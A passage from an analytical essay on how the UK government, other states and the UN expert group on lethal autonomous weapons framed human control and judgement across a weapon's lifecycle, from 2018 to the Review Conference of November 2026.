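The government replied in February 2024 that it had already committed to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement" over the whole lifecycle. It said such control "must always be considered across a system's full lifecycle". The committee had asked for control to be embedded at every stage, which is a stronger demand than human involvement at many points that adds up to control overall. The government did not address the committee's remark about selecting and attacking targets.

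The difference between human control and human involvement is easy to miss. In the April 2024 debate on the report, Lord Clement-Jones welcomed a government commitment to ensure human control "at all stages" of an autonomous weapon's lifecycle (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024), but the government had promised human involvement at those stages.

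The UK Government was clearer about what may change from one weapon to another. It wrote that the controls "will vary depending upon the nature of the capability and context of use", while "the requirement of lawful and ethical effect is immutable". An engagement at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. These examples are sensible, but the fixed requirement is an outcome, so a weapon that reliably struck only lawful targets could meet it even if nobody had judged the particular attack. That would suit the substitute reading of the lifecycle account.

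Another passage in the same reply suits the additive reading better. The government divided its controls into three periods:

- **Before use:** policy, risk management, testing and the training of operators.
- **During use:** the targeting process, setting the system's parameters, monitoring its performance and managing the battlespace.
- **After use:** reports, investigations and updates to the system.

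The government called this a "layered approach" and said the layers would give commanders and operators an understanding of the weapon and effective limits on it, so that they could fulfil their own legal and ethical obligations. This implies that the earlier layers do not discharge those obligations for them. It is one of the better statements of the British case, but the government gave "setting system parameters" only as an example of control during use and did not say which parameters a commander must set.

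The government also used the lifecycle account to reject a definition proposed by the Lords committee. The committee wanted a "fully" autonomous weapon defined as one that finds, chooses and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The government argued that this definition was based on what a system might do in one part of its lifecycle, regardless of controls that people apply at other points. A ban based on the definition could then cover a weapon whose users always prevented it from acting autonomously.

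This argument has some merit. A drone with an autonomous mode that its owners have permanently locked is less dangerous than one without the lock, and a definition based on potential would treat them alike. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the ministry's public promise in January 2021 that no British weapon would be *capable* of attacking without human control. That promise set a test based on capability, which the government thought unfair three years later.

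The committee wanted Parliament to see an effective system of legal reviews, with thresholds for when a weapon that learns needs a new one. The government said that reviews are not "review and release" events and that a fresh one would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon. This commitment set no threshold and was looser than the ministry's promise elsewhere of a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. The government mostly agreed with the Lords on training. It was exploring a separate trade of "AI-enabled military operator", with licences and regular recertification, though it doubted that operators would need an engineer's knowledge of the system.

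The committee had asked for a demonstration, but the government described its procedures instead. It could have taken one weapon already in service, such as a ship's defence gun, and shown who sets its target profile, who decides when to switch it to automatic mode and who can stop it. The campaigners who wrote to the Defence Secretary in 2020 had also wanted case studies of this kind.

### Where other governments placed control in 2018

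Several governments presented their own accounts of the human role in Geneva around the time of the UK's working paper. They agreed that the early stages of a weapon's lifecycle matter, but differed on how much weight to give the last stage.

The United States took the position closest to the UK's. In its paper for the August 2018 session, it argued that the main issue was whether a weapon carries out the intentions of the commanders and operators who use it. This depends heavily on engineers, testers and trainers to ensure that the weapon does what its users expect. The United States preferred the term "human judgement", and observed that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike may have plenty of control but exercise hardly any judgement. The campaign group Article 36 had made much the same complaint about button-pressing but, unlike the United States, concluded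 that states needed a new standard.

The American account refers to the commander's intention, which links it to the particular attack, because a commander who launches a weapon must intend something by it. The British account lacks this link. The link can be loose, though, because an intention can be broad. A commander might intend to "destroy the column on the north road" or to "destroy any armour in the province this week", and a well-tested munition might carry out either intention faithfully.

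In a joint paper in November 2017, France and Germany wanted people to keep making the ultimate decisions about lethal force. In a joint paper in August 2018, Estonia and Finland stressed the last human interaction before a weapon delivers force, consistent with Estonia's April remark about the decision to use a weapon.

A useful way to test a lifecycle account is to identify the last person who can change the result. For the loitering munition, that person is the operator who can abort the dive, as long as the radio link works. If the enemy jams the link, it is whoever launched the munition up to 40 minutes earlier. Everything that designers, testers and lawyers have done affects the strike through what that person knows and can limit.

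However, the test sets no limit on how early the last interaction can be. For a landmine, that interaction may be when a soldier lays it, months before anyone steps on it. The Dutch advisers who favoured a "wider loop" in 2015 could also have accepted the test, since they placed the crucial decision with the people who plan and launch an attack. A state that wants human judgement close to the strike needs a further rule about time or changing circumstances.

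### Lifecycle language in the group's texts, 2019 to 2025

The expert group's 2019 guiding principles gave the lifecycle idea its widest endorsement. Under the third principle, human-machine interaction "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages of the life cycle". The interaction should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law, and its quality and extent depend on the operational context and the weapon. The principle does not require interaction at any particular stage. Across all the principles, the provision closest to addressing the time of use calls for a responsible chain of human command and control.

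Governments could satisfy that wording with very different arrangements. One might require an operator to approve each target, while another might rely on a careful design team and a commander who signs a launch order. Both could point to interaction at "various stages", which is probably why every state could agree to the wording.

In March 2023 the UK co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons with the United States and several allies. The government summarised them in its reply to the Lords, quoting two headings, one on preventing weapons that by their nature cannot comply with IHL and the other "Regulatory Measures to Ensure Accountability". The articles would have obliged states to develop only weapons whose effects in an attack people can anticipate and control to the extent that distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of use. Developers would therefore have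 to consider the attack when designing the weapon. An engineer who proposes a 60-minute search, for instance, would have to ask whether any commander could foresee its effects.

Two months later, the UK and 51 other states welcomed a focus on what the UK Government called "an appropriate level of human involvement throughout the life-cycle". In its report that year, the expert group called on states to ensure compliance with IHL throughout the lifecycle, according to Digital Watch's summary. When necessary, states should also limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation, and train the operators. A commander can set these limits for a mission, so the group had begun to set out measures specific to the time of use.

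The GGE on LAWS went further in the rolling text of December 2025, which treats the two periods in separate parts. The text includes one short line on the lifecycle, that states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle". It also lists more specific measures, including legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and steps to counter bias in data and operators' excessive trust in machines. Designers would also have to review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A battery that adds 20 minutes of flight could fall under this rule because it changes the effects a commander has to anticipate.

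For the time of use, the draft lists five measures:

- A human must assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible for using the weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
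- Someone must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must be able to destroy or disable itself.
- It must operate within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

The group introduced the whole list with "should", so the measures were recommendations. But the draft firmly prohibits using a weapon whose effects in attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. No amount of testing could exempt a weapon, because the prohibition depends on the circumstances of use.

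| Text | Across the lifecycle | At the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 guiding principles | Human-machine interaction "at various stages" | A responsible chain of human command and control |
| 2023 draft articles | Develop only weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control | Apply the existing rules of IHL and keep people accountable |
| 2023 report of the group | Comply with IHL throughout | When necessary, limit targets, duration, area and scale |
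| Rolling text, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with reviews, testing and training | Human legal assessment; limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements; deactivation or self-destruction |

The right-hand column grew considerably in six years. By the end of 2025, the draft contained most of the limits that the UK named in its 2020 paper but left out of its 2022 policy. It still gave no figures and did not specify whether the human legal assessment must take place once for each attack or could cover everything a weapon does after activation.

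Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in January 2026 the chair explained to observers why he had moved the wording on human judgement and control to the part of the text on obligations specific to these weapons. The move made it harder to read human control as a general remark about international humanitarian law. In March, Belgium warned delegations not to delete paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

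The earlier stages still drew interest. At a side event that month, listed in the UN disarmament office's record of the session, SIPRI and Canada's defence department presented work on procurement. They consider this stage consequential because it is when officials specify how people and machines will interact.

### The elements adopted in September 2026

The text changed a good deal between December and September. By the July draft, the chair had removed the restriction to military objects. The ICRC wanted a tighter version restored, limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasted these with a civilian bus that soldiers use for a day. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries them but may be protected again by the time the weapon strikes.

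This restriction matters to the lifecycle argument because it affects how long an earlier judgement stays valid. An engineer can draw up a target profile for a type of tank and expect tanks to be military objectives ten years later, but the status of a bus depends on who is using it at the time. Without the restriction, people close to the attack must make more of the legal judgements, and the July draft gave them one fewer limit to rely on. The same draft had fairly demanding lifecycle requirements, including that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

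According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that the lifecycle measures in the final report of 4 September are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. The report also requires control and human judgement, and specifies how people exercise them.

Until the summer, delegations had been discussing "human judgement and control". In the reordered phrase, "control and human judgement", "human" describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that the control may come from software, such as a programmed boundary or a timer. One delegation objected during the final session that states needed to keep the concept of *human* control to establish who would be legally responsible for a war crime. The delegation preferred the original paragraph but offered to accept a compromise that included an Irish proposal, according to another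 United Nations transcript. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21, reported that wording on human control and protection had dropped out of the text.

The word order matters because states chose the phrase after years of argument about exactly these words, and those that wanted a weaker text will cite it. Its importance can be overstated, though, since human judgement is still in the text and IHL still binds the people who plan and decide on attacks.

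Türkiye stated its interpretation of the text hours before it was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and that states should not read them as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand.

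Few of those who want more human control demand that a person operate the weapon throughout. The point about authorised parameters is more open-ended, because those parameters might allow a ten-minute search of a field or a week-long patrol of a border.

The chair made the most precise statement about the time of use in the same meeting, while explaining what counts as an autonomous weapon. The text distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a category of targets. He said a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the system decides which objects to attack within a category, it meets the text's characterisation of an autonomous weapon.

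On the chair's explanation, if a commander identifies a column of eight tanks and sends the loitering munition against it, the weapon may fall outside the group's characterisation for that attack. If the commander instead sends it to look for armoured vehicles in the valley, it falls inside, however carefully engineers defined "armoured vehicle" and however long they tested the software. The classification therefore depends on a decision in the targeting cycle, and work in the development cycle, such as setting a target profile, does not change it.

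*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, raises a different difficulty. The adopted text describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and components "operating together", where earlier drafts had required them to be functionally integrated. In a military network, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire. The combination can change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to say in advance what the weapon system consists of.

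Any account that follows a weapon from policy to use has difficulty with strikes that combine separate sensors and launchers. Each component will have its own requirement, trials and perhaps legal review, but the combination that carries out a particular strike may have existed for only a few minutes, and no project team will have tested it as a whole. Sari suggests that states might have to review components merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack, and doubts whether the group intended this. Even if states did review them, the commander on the day might be the first person able to consider the combination.

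### What the Review Conference left open

The expert group asked the Seventh Review Conference to endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and to decide how the work should continue. The UK had welcomed the report and wanted a mandate with broad support. The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (quoted in Løvold). Work on the text will continue until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The delegates left the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

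They also dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" on the last night. Both terms are relevant to the point of use. The firmest rule in the December draft prohibited using weapons with effects that people cannot anticipate and limit, and commanders limit effects mainly by restricting area, duration and targets. The group may still write such rules into the instrument, but its mandate does not require it to.

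Lifecycle measures will probably survive negotiation more easily than limits on a mission, which are more intrusive. States already carry out tests and train soldiers, they can do both without disclosing much, and neither restricts a commander's decisions in battle. If the group gives up provisions to reach consensus, it could end up with detailed duties for engineers and a general phrase for commanders. That outcome would fit the British account, but it would also fit the view that engineers' work only informs a judgement that commanders must make anyway.

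Under a non-binding instrument, each government could decide how much a commander must judge and how much the government may settle in advance. Russia has asked for that freedom, and Austria warned in September against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A binding instrument would narrow that choice only if its text set limits on it. Earlier in the week of the conference, delegates had discussed a text whose main purpose would be to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". An instrument that merely codified IHL would still require precautions in every attack but leave states to disagree about how much a single attack can include.
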